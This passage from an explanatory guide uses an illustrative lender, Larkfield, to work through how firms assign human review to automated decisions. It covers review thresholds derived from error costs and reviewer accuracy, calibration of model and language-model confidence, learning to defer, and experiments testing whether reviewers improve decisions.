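A firm can use different positions within one process. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a layered model that combines them according to the stakes, such as the value of a loan. They also describe how each arrangement tends to fail. People in the loop start rubber-stamping when they have too many cases, people on the loop lose vigilance or tire of alerts, and layered systems suffer from unclear rules about who passes a case to whom. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds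 that the layers should inform each other. In its example, a radiologist overrides a faulty result and also reports the pattern to those who oversee the system as a whole. Similarly, a reviewer at Larkfield who keeps correcting the income of seasonal workers should tell the team that maintains the model, so that they can fix the recurring error.

Firms that borrow from several schemes need to check how each one defines its terms. PDPC uses "over the loop" for a supervisor who can take over when something unexpected happens, like a driver using GPS. Darapaneni and colleagues use it for someone who sets objectives and reviews overall results without seeing individual cases.

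All of these schemes rest on argument, and none comes with a test of whether firms that sort their decisions this way make fewer harmful mistakes. Some research supports the idea that the value of human intervention depends on the task, but Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023) still called the role of task context under-researched when they introduced their retail field experiment in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*.

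A more basic objection concerns the ladder that most schemes assume, in which a person moves from out of the loop to on the loop and then in the loop as risk rises. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows Baum and Laux, who hold that "in" and "on" differ in kind. A person in the loop is a necessary part of producing the decision, while a person on the loop stands outside the process and can correct it. Someone who must approve every output, and does so as a matter of routine, provides no oversight. This seems right, and it means that moving a decision up the ladder can make oversight worse. A supervisor with time to investigate 20 unusual approvals may well catch more mistakes than a reviewer who must click through 600.

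### Six decisions, sorted

The table applies the six criteria to Larkfield. The assignments are illustrative, and another firm could reasonably choose differently.

| Decision | Position | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Refund a £12 late fee | Out of the loop; a person samples paid refunds each month | The sum is small and easy to correct. Customers complain about wrong refusals but not about wrong payments, so somebody has to look for those |
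| Match a supplier's invoice to the order and delivery note | Out of the loop if all three agree; in the loop if they don't, or if the bank details are new | The task is narrow and frequent. A person can phone the supplier, and money sent to a fraudster rarely comes back |
| Refuse a loan | In the loop | The harm can be serious, Larkfield never sees its mistakes, and the applicant may know facts that the form left out |
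| Hold an account for suspected fraud | On the loop; a person reviews each hold within hours, and it lapses if nobody confirms it | Money can leave in seconds, so a review beforehand would be too slow, but a long hold can leave the customer unable to pay rent |
| Shortlist job applicants | In the loop, for rejections as well as selections | Rejected candidates disappear from view, and careers vary too much for fixed criteria |
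| Dismiss an employee | A person decides; software at most supplies records | The decision is rare, severe and hard to undo, and managers can find out circumstances that no system records |

The fraud hold is the hardest decision to match with a level of oversight. Darapaneni and colleagues put fraud alerts on the loop, and Kandikatla and Radeljić think the same position may be acceptable for fraud detection. But an alert only prompts someone to look, whereas a hold cuts a customer off from her money. Uber's fine concerned holds of roughly this kind. Larkfield can reduce the problem by having the software block only the suspicious payment and leave the account open, so that a mistake does much less damage while the customer waits for a person to review it.

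Shortlisting faces the same shortage of reviewing time as the ICO's recruitment example, and marking it "in the loop" in a table doesn't give recruiters more time. An employer without enough time should use a few yes-or-no requirements to reduce the number of applications, or treat the early rejections as automated. It shouldn't record those rejections as human decisions just because a recruiter read the top 200 applications.

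### What managers prefer and what firms do

Survey work from 2022 suggests that managers prefer AI for operational decisions over strategic ones, and for decisions that affect individuals only indirectly. This fits the table, where invoice matching is near one end and dismissal at the other. Even so, in a company survey that Hesel reports on for NIM, a market research institute in Nuremberg, some firms already used AI in strategic decisions, to analyse data or even to formulate strategy. Another 20 per cent were running tests and pilots, and 19 per cent were at least considering it.

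When managers get advice from a machine, they seem to treat it as one opinion among several. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) cites empirical studies in which algorithmic output accounts for 25 to 30 per cent of the weight in the final decision. That average could describe a manager who always moves a quarter of the way towards the machine's figure, or one who rubber-stamps the figure every fourth time and ignores it otherwise.

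Bosch and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields including banking, insurance, defence and telecoms. Nearly all treated a human in the loop as today's default, and one retail bank required it for every AI system. The interviews were about developing software with generative AI, so they are indirect evidence for lending or hiring. The researchers also have consulting and research partnerships in some of the same fields, although none interviewed anyone about a project they were consulting on.

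*Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports a less orderly picture from interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, whose employers all used AI in core business processes. Thirteen described a rush to introduce AI without properly considering or reducing the risks, and eight said tools for assessing it were lacking. The researchers recruited the interviewees through their own professional networks, so the proportions can't be generalized to all firms. Still, neither a bank that requires a human in every loop nor a company that installs AI in a hurry has sorted its decisions by how much oversight each one needs.

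### Starting strict and relaxing later

A common plan is to have a person check every case at first, then gradually reduce the checks as evidence builds up. An engineering consultant who had worked on underwater vehicles for the energy industry told Bosch and colleagues that humans should always be in the loop at the start, and that firms could then "incrementally release the human". Interviewees in education technology and enterprise software described the same approach.

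Larkfield could apply this to small repeat loans. For the first few months, the model would only recommend, and a reviewer would decide each case. If the results were good, approvals would go out automatically while a supervisor watched them and reviewers rechecked a random sample. Later, the random rechecks might be the only oversight left. Larkfield would then learn where the model goes wrong while someone can still stop the mistakes. The plan suits approvals better than refusals, because a refusal that no longer gets a proper review falls under the legal rules on automated decisions.

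A clean record during full review, like a high agreement rate, may only mean that the reviewers confirm whatever appears on the screen. The firm would then relax the check because reviewers had failed to catch errors. To avoid this, some reviewers should decide a sample of cases from the file before they see the machine's answer. Pressure to save money also always favors less review. It helps to write down at the start which result would bring full review back, since nobody will want to propose it once the reviewers have moved to other jobs.

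### How many clean cases are enough?

Suppose reviewers have independently checked 300 of these approvals and found no errors. That doesn't show that the model never makes any.

Let p be the true error rate and n the number of cases checked. The chance that one case is right is 1 − p, so the chance that all n are right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The question is how large p could be before a clean run became implausible. Statisticians conventionally draw the line at 5 per cent, which gives

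(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3/n

This is the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on the model's error rate. It is about 1 per cent after 300 clean cases and about 0.1 per cent after 3,000. The actual error rate may be lower than 1 per cent, but if it were higher, a sample of 300 cases would have had a more than 95 per cent chance of containing at least one error.

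Whether an error rate "below about 1 per cent" is good enough depends on the decision. If Larkfield pays 50,000 refunds a year at £12 each, a 1 per cent error rate would cost it £6,000, which is much less than a reviewer's salary. A bank that wrongly froze 1 per cent of 50,000 accounts would cut 500 people off from their money. The next section gives a formula for this comparison.

A single mistake in 300 cases raises the upper limit to about 1.6 per cent, and Larkfield would need roughly 475 cases with only one mistake to bring it back to 1 per cent.

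The calculation also assumes that the sample is representative. Suppose only 15 of the 300 applicants were self-employed. Even with no errors found among them, the error rate for this group could still be as high as about 18 per cent. Larkfield could therefore relax the review for salaried borrowers and keep it for the self-employed until it had more cases.

Repeated testing also raises the chance that a process passes by luck. A process that errs 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 cases without a mistake. If Larkfield tests ten such processes and relaxes oversight of those that pass, the chance that at least one passes by luck is about 40 per cent. Restarting the count after every error until a process gets a clean run also makes a lucky pass more likely.

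Checking 3,000 cases at ten minutes each would occupy all five reviewers for about 17 working days, which Larkfield could spread over several months. Rare decisions should stay with a person, because it would take too long to collect enough cases to check. A firm that dismisses 20 people a year would need 15 years to collect 300 cases, and would have replaced the software several times by then.

### How the sorting goes wrong

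Firms often leave decisions off the list because they don't look like decisions. Tony Bader, co-founder and chief operating officer of Innovative Solutions, argues in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) that if software has ranked the options, summarised the evidence and preselected one option, much of the decision has been made before anyone clicks "approve". His article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how often this happens. Larkfield's software, for example, might rank applications by expected profit, leaving those at the bottom to wait four days. Some applicants would then give up without being refused, because of a ranking to which nobody had assigned a level of oversight.

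Bader suggests that firms should "map influence" as well as accountability, recording what the system ranked, filtered, summarised or set as the default. One way is to work backwards from a few cases that ended badly for the customer, recording each point where a different output would have changed the result. Some of these points will deserve more attention than the final approval.

A decision can also keep its level of oversight after the reason for that level no longer applies. The 3,000 clean cases came from one version of the model and the applicants of that period. If the supplier replaces the model, Larkfield no longer has good evidence of the model's error rate, because the new version may fail on different people even if it is better on average. Larkfield might not even know about the change. Ten of the professionals McCormack and colleagues interviewed complained of having to take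 other companies' compliance on blind faith, so a contract should at least require notice of updates.

The stakes of a decision can rise while the model stays the same. If Larkfield raises its limit for "small repeat loans" from £500 to £5,000, the loans will probably keep both their label and their light oversight, even though a mistake can now do up to ten times as much harm. The underwater-vehicle consultant described a similar mistake to Bosch and colleagues. Engineers had extended a vehicle's autonomy without repeating the controlled tests, and after the third obstacle the $5 million machine went off course and triggered its emergency stop. The engineers were still working in a controlled environment, whereas a lender that extends its software's authority without new checks does so with real applicants.

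## Setting the point at which a case goes to a person

After sorting decisions by type, a firm still has to choose which cases within each type a person should review. Larkfield may let software approve small repeat loans by itself, but some of those approvals are much more likely to be wrong than others, and a reviewer's time is more useful on those. The review threshold is the estimated chance of machine error above which a case goes to a person. A firm can calculate this threshold from the cost of errors, the cost of reviews and the quality of its reviewers, instead of picking a round number.

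### The formula

Let e be the chance that the machine is wrong about a case, C the cost of a wrong decision and r the cost of a review. If nobody reviews the case, the expected cost is e × C.

A review costs r and doesn't remove all the risk, because the reviewer may miss the machine's error or turn a correct decision into a wrong one. The detection rate, d, is the share of the machine's wrong outputs that reviewers correct. The false override rate, f, is the share of its correct outputs that they change to wrong ones. The expected cost with a review is therefore

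r + e(1 − d)C + (1 − e)fC

The second term is the cost of the errors the reviewer misses, and the third is the cost of the errors she adds. Review pays when the whole sum is less than eC, which simplifies to

e·d − (1 − e)·f > r/C

The left side is the amount by which a review lowers the chance of a wrong final decision. Solving for e gives the threshold:

e > (r/C + f) / (d + f)

A perfect reviewer catches every error and adds none, so d = 1 and f = 0, and the formula simplifies to e > r/C. This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who analysed the trade-off between errors and rejected cases in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to his 1957 work. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the example of an answer with a 30 per cent chance of being faulty. Sending it to a person is worthwhile if the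 review costs 20 per cent of the loss it would prevent, but not if it costs 40 per cent.

Chow's rule is easy to remember, but it assumes a perfect reviewer and so makes review look better than it is. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a version that allows for fallible reviewers, using a single figure for the chance that the decision is still wrong after review. Splitting that figure into d and f shows that a reviewer's effect depends on the cases she gets. If the machine is nearly always right, she has few errors to catch and many correct decisions that she might wrongly change.

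### Ten thousand approvals

Suppose Larkfield's software makes 10,000 approvals a month in Germany that could go out without review. A review costs €12, including overheads, and a wrong decision costs €600, so r/C is 2 per cent. Reviewers wrongly change 2 per cent of correct approvals. (These figures, and all others for Larkfield in this section, are illustrative.) The threshold then depends on how many errors the reviewers catch:

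| Detection rate | Review cases with a chance of error above |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 7.7% |
| 20% | 18.2% |

The threshold would be 2 per cent with perfect reviewers. If reviewers miss half the errors, a manager may want them to check more cases, but fewer qualify for review under the formula because each €12 review catches fewer errors.

Of the 10,000 approvals, 8,000 have a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, 1,500 have a 6 per cent chance and 500 have a 25 per cent chance. The expected number of errors is therefore 80 + 90 + 125 = 295. With a detection rate of 50 per cent, only the riskiest 500 approvals are above the threshold.

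| Policy | Cost of reviews | Wrong decisions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | €0 | 295 | €177,000 |
| Review the riskiest 500 | €6,000 | 240 | €150,000 |
| Review everything | €120,000 | about 342 | €324,960 |

Full review costs the most, partly because of the reviewers' pay and partly because of the errors they would introduce. They would correct about 148 of the 295 errors but wrongly overturn 2 per cent of the 9,705 correct approvals, adding about 194 new errors. Larkfield would end up with more wrong decisions than with no review, so full review would be a bad policy even if the reviewers were unpaid. Most of the new errors would be in the safest group, where reviewers would fix 40 errors and create 158.

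This result depends on the false override rate. If reviewers overturned only 0.2 per cent of correct approvals, full review would cut wrong decisions to about 167. It would still cost about €220,000, more than no review, but a firm that cared mainly about the number of errors might choose it.

Full review reduces errors only if reviewers are more accurate than the machine on the cases they see. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested this condition on software that predicts when the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. On the days that their rule sent to review, the software was right 93 per cent of the time. Without review, the system's overall accuracy was 92.7 per cent. Simulated reviewers who were right 90 per cent of the time lowered it to 91.3 per cent, and those who were right 95 per cent of the time raised it to 93.6 per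 cent.

Larkfield might gain more from better reviews than from more of them. If its reviewers caught 80 per cent of errors instead of half, the 6 per cent group would also be worth reviewing, and the monthly cost would fall from €150,000 to about €119,000. Larkfield could spend part of that saving on phone calls to applicants or more time per file. This calculation depends on d and f, which Larkfield has to measure on cases with known answers as part of auditing the reviewer's job.

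### Estimating the chance of error

Larkfield also has to estimate e, which its credit model doesn't supply directly. The model estimates the chance that a borrower will default, but a borrower can default on a loan that was sound to approve, or repay one that was reckless. Larkfield therefore has to define an error first. It could count an approval as an error if an experienced reviewer would refuse the loan after studying the full file without seeing the machine's answer. The firm can then have experienced reviewers decide a sample of past approvals this way, and fit a second, simpler model to predict where they disagree with the machine. Reviewers make mistakes too, so some cases need a second opinion. Lonkar recommends recording ambiguous cases as ambiguous rather than forcing a single answer.

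The estimates are useful only if they are calibrated, which means that they match how often the machine is actually wrong. When it gives 80 per cent confidence, it should be right about 80 per cent of the time. Suppose Larkfield checks 1,500 approvals against its experts' decisions:

| Estimated chance of error | Approvals checked | Found wrong | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 12 | 1.2% |
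| 5% | 400 | 36 | 9% |
| 25% | 100 | 24 | 24% |

The usual summary of such a table is the expected calibration error, the average gap between the estimated and actual rates, weighted by the number of cases. Here it is only about 1.3 percentage points, but the gap in the middle row matters because the two rates fall on either side of the 7.7 per cent threshold. Larkfield would send these 400 approvals out unreviewed on an estimate of 5 per cent, although their actual error rate of 9 per cent makes them worth reviewing. An error of the same size in the bottom row would not change which cases are reviewed. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes the same point about Chow's rule: with a cost ratio of 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A firm should therefore check its estimates most carefully near the threshold.

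Good calibration isn't enough either. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a system that always gives its average accuracy as its confidence is perfectly calibrated but can't separate right answers from wrong ones. On Larkfield's 10,000 approvals, such a system would report a 2.95 per cent chance of error every time. That is below the threshold, so no case would reach a reviewer.

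The estimate must also cover the whole decision. Suppose Larkfield uses software to read 20 figures from a bank statement, and each figure has a 99 per cent chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. A screen that shows "99% confidence" beside each figure would hide the 18 per cent chance that at least one is wrong. Software can also read a figure correctly but misinterpret it, and a confidence score for reading the digits does not measure that risk. Lonkar gives the example of a payroll payment that software reads correctly but records as money coming in.

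### How far to believe a language model's confidence

A language model can give a percentage when a user asks how sure it is. This is convenient for Larkfield's bank statement summaries, since many commercial models don't reveal the probabilities they calculate internally. Recent tests suggest that the percentage is somewhat informative but is a poor basis for a threshold until a firm has checked it on its own cases.

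In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions in a preregistered study. The models' average confidence was 88 per cent, but they were right 79 per cent of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death and gave the chance that the guess was close. When "close" meant within a year, their average confidence was 34.2 per cent and the real probability was 9.6 per cent. Overconfidence on hard questions is a problem for a rule that sends cases to a person when the model's confidence is low, because hard cases are the ones that most need review.

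Models that reason at length before answering did much better on the lifespan questions, with an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and firms can now buy stronger ones.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test from July 2026, covers some later models. It put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each, and used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and states 25 per cent confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, close to a human volunteer at 0.105. Five models did worse than such a guesser. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1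 Flash-Lite, a recent model, so buying a newer version doesn't guarantee better confidence figures.

The Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy, which makes that ranking harder to interpret. A model that is right three-quarters of the time and always reports 75 per cent confidence also scores 0.1875, although it is perfectly calibrated. The questions are also unlike office work. They include ones about the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book and the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Larkfield cannot learn from either study how often a model that reports 95 per cent confidence in an applicant's income has read the statement correctly.

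Small models, which a firm might prefer because they are cheap and can run on its own computers, seem to be worse at stating how confident they should be. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters give nearly maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they are right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that models' internal calculations contain a well-calibrated signal of accuracy, but that the percentage they put into words hardly depends on it. Reading that signal requires access to the model's internals, which most business customers don't have.

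### When the estimate is unreliable

The simplest remedy is to correct the estimates with the firm's own results. In Larkfield's table, approvals with an estimated 5 per cent chance of error were wrong 9 per cent of the time, so Larkfield can treat every "5 per cent" as 9 per cent. This method is called histogram binning. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists it among the ways to recalibrate a finished model, along with Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve instead of correcting each band separately. Correction works only if the original scores vary with accuracy. If a model gives 95 per cent confidence for everything, recalibration can replace that figure with the model's actual average accuracy, but the firm still can't tell from the scores which cases to review.

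In that case the firm needs another signal. It could ask the language model the same question several times and send the case to a person if the answers differ. If the supplier reveals the probabilities behind each word, these may separate right answers from wrong ones better than the stated percentage does. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* found this for small models, but earlier work found stated confidence more reliable than those probabilities in some models trained on human feedback. The firm can also check the arithmetic. On a bank statement, the opening balance plus payments in, minus payments out, should equal the closing balance. If it doesn't, a person should look, however high the stated confidence. Lonkar adds that a failed check doesn't prove that the software misread the page, since the document may be inconsistent.

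More elaborate estimates don't always produce better decisions. Yu and colleagues trained a model on six kinds of warning signal to predict when the river software would be wrong. It ranked the errors slightly better than the software's own confidence score did, but following it cost 0.567 units a day, where one unit is the cost of a review, compared with 0.416 for Chow's rule with the plain confidence score. It also sent 44 per cent of days to review, against 31 per cent under Chow's rule. In their example, missing a warm day cost so much that a predicted cool day went to review if its estimated chance of error was above 1 per cent. The model had to learn such small probabilities from only 1,195 cases, about 8 per cent of them errors. Larkfield would be in a similar position with 1,500 checked approvals, so it should start with a simple score and correct it.

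### Learning to defer

So far, d and f have been averages for all reviewers and all cases. But one of Larkfield's reviewers may be very good at reading the accounts of self-employed borrowers, while another rarely improves on the machine in those cases. Learning to defer is a way of training software to choose, case by case, whether the machine or the person should decide. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel presented the approach in *Predict Responsibly* in 2018.

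Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that if all mistakes are equally serious and the expert's time is free, the best rule hands over a case whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. A case on which the model has only a 60 per cent chance of being right should stay with the model if the expert has a 50 per cent chance. Chow's rule leaves out this comparison because it applies the same fixed penalty to every case it hands over.

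Mozannar and Sontag's method adds "defer" to the model's list of possible answers and trains all the answers together, rewarding deferral on cases that the expert got right. They describe a population with two groups, in which the expert handles the larger group perfectly and the model is too simple to handle both. If engineers train the model first and add the referral rule later, the model fits both groups badly. Training the two together lets the model specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. They criticise the earlier method of Madras and his co-authors for not letting the model adapt to its expert in this way.

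Businesses will find it difficult to get suitable data. Each training case needs the applicant's details, the correct decision and the reviewer's own decision. Larkfield's ordinary records are unsuitable because they mostly show what reviewers decided after seeing the machine's answer, and only for cases it had already sent them. Software trained on these records would learn little about how reviewers handle the cases they normally never see. Collecting 1,000 suitable decisions from one reviewer, at ten minutes each, would take about 28 of her working days, and the results would lose much of their value if she left or improved.

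In the river experiment, two adapted versions of learning to defer cost 1.048 and 1.310 units a day, far more than Chow's rule. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the method, because Yu and colleagues simulated reviewers who were equally likely to be wrong on any case, so the software had no particular strengths to learn. Still, the result shows that the method can do worse than a simple rule when it has little to learn from. A firm with five reviewers probably only needs to keep a separate d and f for a few broad kinds of case and send the self-employed borrowers' applications to whoever is best at judging them.

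### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

The formula used the same €600 for the machine's error and for the reviewer's. But when a reviewer wrongly overturns an approval, the result is a wrong refusal, which harms somebody else. Let A be the cost of a wrong approval and B the cost of a wrong refusal. Reviewing an approval then pays when

e·d·A − (1 − e)·f·B > r

For a refusal, A and B change places. With half the errors caught and 2 per cent false overrides, the two thresholds can end up far apart:

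| How Larkfield prices the errors | Threshold for approvals | Threshold for refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Both cost €600 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| A wrong refusal costs €300, its own lost profit | 5.9% | 14.8% |
| A wrong refusal costs €1,200, including harm to the applicant | 11.1% | 3.9% |

Larkfield will mostly check approvals if it counts only its own money, but refusals need more attention if it also counts the harm a wrong refusal does to the applicant. Larkfield has already decided to have a person review every refusal, but it could use the third row to decide which ones to spend the most time on. A firm that hasn't made that decision should consider whose losses to count, because including the applicant's lowers the threshold for refusals from 14.8 to 3.9 per cent.

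Different predictions can need very different thresholds for review. Yu and colleagues treated missing a dangerously warm day in a river as 100 times as bad as doing a review, and a false alarm as three times as bad. If reviewers made no mistakes, a prediction that the river was safe needed checking when its chance of error was above 1 per cent, while a prediction of danger needed checking only above 33.3 per cent.

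Unequal costs also make the number of errors a misleading measure of success. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) gives an example from tennis, where the Hawk-Eye camera system corrects human line calls. The study compared an engineering estimate with one that also allowed for how people respond to the system. In the second estimate, fewer errors remained, but they did more total damage if a mistaken "in" call costs $4,000 and a mistaken "out" call costs $400. A lender that reports only its total number of wrong decisions could likewise overlook a rise in what they cost.

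### When reviewers run out of time

Applying the threshold requires enough reviewer time for every case above it. Larkfield's five reviewers can handle about 3,600 cases a month, but they also have refusals, fraud holds and invoices to check. Suppose they have time for only 300 of the 500 risky approvals. Yu and colleagues show that a firm in this position should review the cases with the largest expected saving, which here is C(e·d − (1 − e)·f) − r.

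A firm should first review the cases where review is expected to save the most money, which are not always the cases most likely to be wrong. Reviewing an approval with a 25 per cent chance of error saves an expected €54 when a mistake costs €600. Reviewing a larger loan approval with only a 6 per cent chance of error saves about €55 when a mistake costs €6,000, so it should come first. If some reviews take much longer than others, the firm should compare the expected saving per minute of review.

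Reviewers' spare time doesn't justify lowering the threshold. If Larkfield gave its reviewers the 1,500 approvals with a 6 per cent chance of error to keep them busy, and charged their time at the usual rate, it would lose nearly €8,000 a month. Even if their time cost nothing, Larkfield shouldn't send them cases with less than about a 3.8 per cent chance of error, because reviewers who catch half the errors would introduce more errors than they correct.

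Firms that can't say what a review or an error costs can instead limit the number of cases that reviewers take. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes another approach, in which the firm sets a maximum error rate for automatic decisions and automates as many cases as that allows. Both methods still imply a cost for an error. If Larkfield leaves approvals with a 6 per cent chance of error unreviewed, it is acting as though a wrong decision costs less than about €1,070, since above that figure a review would be worth the money. Working out this implied cost is a good way to start a discussion with managers who say they can't name one.

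### Groups that go to review more often

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 300 of the 400 approvals in the middle row of Larkfield's calibration table went to salaried borrowers and 100 to self-employed ones. The experts found 12 errors in the first group (4 per cent) and 24 in the second (24 per cent). If Larkfield corrects the estimate to 9 per cent for everyone, it will review 300 salaried borrowers' cases that don't need review and still greatly underestimate the risk for the self-employed. Lonkar warns that the expected calibration error can hide such problems and recommends checking calibration separately for different categories.

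With separate estimates, Larkfield would review all the self-employed borrowers in this band and none of the salaried ones. Whether this treats the self-employed worse depends on the software's decision. A review gives someone who was refused a second chance, but it delays a loan that was approved and creates a small risk that the borrower will wrongly lose it. Review would also leave the groups unequal. If reviewers caught half the errors, about 13.5 per cent of the reviewed decisions for self-employed borrowers would still be wrong, compared with 4 per cent of the unreviewed decisions for salaried ones.

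So equal review rates are the wrong goal, but Larkfield should compare the groups' waiting times and their error rates after review. If one group's cases keep going to reviewers because the model has too little information about them, more training data or an extra question on the form may help that group more than permanent review. Larkfield should get legal advice before using sex, ethnic origin or another protected characteristic to set a threshold.

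### Errors that never reach the threshold

Even if every estimate is right, most of Larkfield's errors escape review. The approvals below the threshold are so numerous that they contain 170 of the 295 expected errors. Larkfield deliberately accepts these errors because finding them would cost more than they do. The threshold will also never catch confident errors, where the machine badly misjudges a case but gives it a 1 per cent chance of error, and Larkfield won't learn about them from its reviewers.

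*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, helps explain where such errors come from by distinguishing ambiguous cases from novel ones. In an ambiguous case, similar applicants have had different outcomes, or the model is too simple to capture the pattern. A well-calibrated model gives the case a middling score, and it goes to a person. A novel case is unlike anything in the training data, and a model can be badly wrong about it while its score looks normal. Larkfield's restaurant owner could be a novel case if the training data left out the pandemic months.

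When Yu and colleagues moved their software from the Columbia River to ten other river stations, where novel cases were common, between 33.6 and 82.8 per cent of its predictions were wrong. Chow's rule, which relied on the software's confidence, sent only 8.2 to 35.6 per cent of days to review. A separate check that compared each day's measurements with the training data flagged every day at every station. This was crude, since it meant reviewing everything, but it did show that the software was unsuited to these stations. Larkfield could add a similar check for applicants who differ greatly from its past customers, and send them to a person whatever their score.

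A check of this kind finds only the differences that it measures. To find the rest, a firm has to review a random sample of the cases below the threshold. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a guide to testing business AI by staff of the consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends regularly reviewing a representative sample of all outputs, whatever their automatic scores, to catch kinds of failure that the scores miss. By the formula, each review of a case below the threshold costs more than it saves, but it gives the firm information about its own estimates.

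Suppose that 300 of the 9,500 approvals below the threshold come from a new broker who exaggerates incomes, and that 30 per cent of them are wrong although the model estimates an error rate of 1 per cent. A random sample of 200 approvals a month, costing €2,400, has about an 85 per cent chance of including at least one of the 90 wrong approvals. If reviewers recognise only half the errors they see, the chance of finding one falls to about 61 per cent. One error may not be enough to reveal a pattern, so Larkfield would benefit from taking extra samples from new brokers, new products and customer groups it knows little about. It then has to weight the results when it calculates an overall error rate, because those groups are over-represented.

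Here too, reviewers should decide before they see the software's answer, and a colleague should check any disagreement before it affects the customer's loan. Without that second check, at a 2 per cent false override rate, about four sound borrowers a month would lose their approval because Larkfield had included them in a sample to test its software.

### What the formula should not decide

Some wrong decisions shouldn't be treated, as they have been so far, as costs that savings elsewhere can offset. If Larkfield's software refused women because they were pregnant, the firm couldn't justify leaving those refusals unreviewed by showing that a review costs €12 and that there are few such cases.

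One answer is to assign such errors a very high cost, but the formula still doesn't send every case to a person. As C grows, r/C approaches zero, but the threshold falls only to f/(d + f), which is about 3.8 per cent with Larkfield's reviewers. It falls no further because the high cost applies to the reviewers' false overrides as well as to the machine's errors. Under the formula, cases below that threshold go unreviewed, however grave the harm.

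These cases therefore need separate rules, which Larkfield applies before it calculates anything. A customer in the UK who asks for human intervention in a significant automated decision must get it, even if the estimated chance of error is 1 per cent. A person must also handle any German refusal that Larkfield may not lawfully automate, however low the estimate. Larkfield might add rules of its own, for example that a person handles every case in which a customer mentions a serious illness. It can then use the formula to allocate the remaining reviewing time.

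Lonkar proposes something similar for the software itself. Before a firm automates decisions with it, the software must pass a separate test for each kind of critical error, such as a wrong amount or a payment assigned to the wrong person, and a good average can't make up for failing one test. The firm sets the limits before it sees the results, and if no threshold meets every limit, it doesn't automate the decision. Lonkar would express losses in money only where evidence supports the figure, and would otherwise record the severity and frequency of errors. The framework is theoretical, with no trial in a real firm, but its rule about averages would have mattered to Larkfield, whose overall calibration looked excellent while a quarter of one group's approvals were wrong.

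## Testing whether a reviewer improves the decisions

The formula for the review threshold uses the reviewers' detection rate and false override rate, which few firms know. A firm can measure both with a fairly simple test. The result may be poor, because in published experiments people working with a machine have, on average, done worse than the better of the two alone.

### The three-way test

The firm needs three results on the same cases: how often the machine is right alone, how often reviewers are right without it, and how often they are right when they see its recommendation. Suppose Larkfield has 600 past applications for which it knows the right decision, none of them used to train the model. (All of Larkfield's figures in this section are illustrative.) Each reviewer decides half of her cases from the file alone and half with the recommendation on screen. Other reviewers get the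 same cases with the conditions swapped, so every case is reviewed both ways and no reviewer sees the same case twice. Reviewers get their usual ten minutes, since extra time would make them seem more accurate than they are at work.

| Who decides | Right decisions out of 600 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 516 | 86% |
| Reviewers alone | 480 | 80% |
| Reviewers who see the software's recommendation | 504 | 84% |

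Reviewers with the software beat reviewers without it by four points. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call this human augmentation. They reserve "synergy" for a combination that beats both the person alone and the machine alone, and Larkfield's combination scored two points below the software alone. A supplier could truthfully advertise the four-point gain, but it shows only that the software helps the reviewers. If Larkfield may lawfully let the software decide alone, the relevant question is whether adding reviewers improves the decisions. The comparison between reviewers with and without the software is the right one where the law requires a person to decide.

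The detection rate d and the false override rate f explain the result. Let a be the machine's accuracy by itself. Leaving out the cost of reviews, the threshold formula reduces to a condition for review to make decisions more accurate:

d/f > a/(1 − a)

Larkfield's reviewers corrected 40 of the software's 84 errors and wrongly overturned 52 of its 516 correct decisions, so d is about 48 per cent, f is about 10 per cent, and d/f is about 4.7. The ratio would have to be above 6.1 for review to help. If the software were right 97 per cent of the time, the ratio would have to be above 32. A reviewer who improves on a mediocre model may therefore do harm after the firm buys a better one, even if she reviews as well as before.

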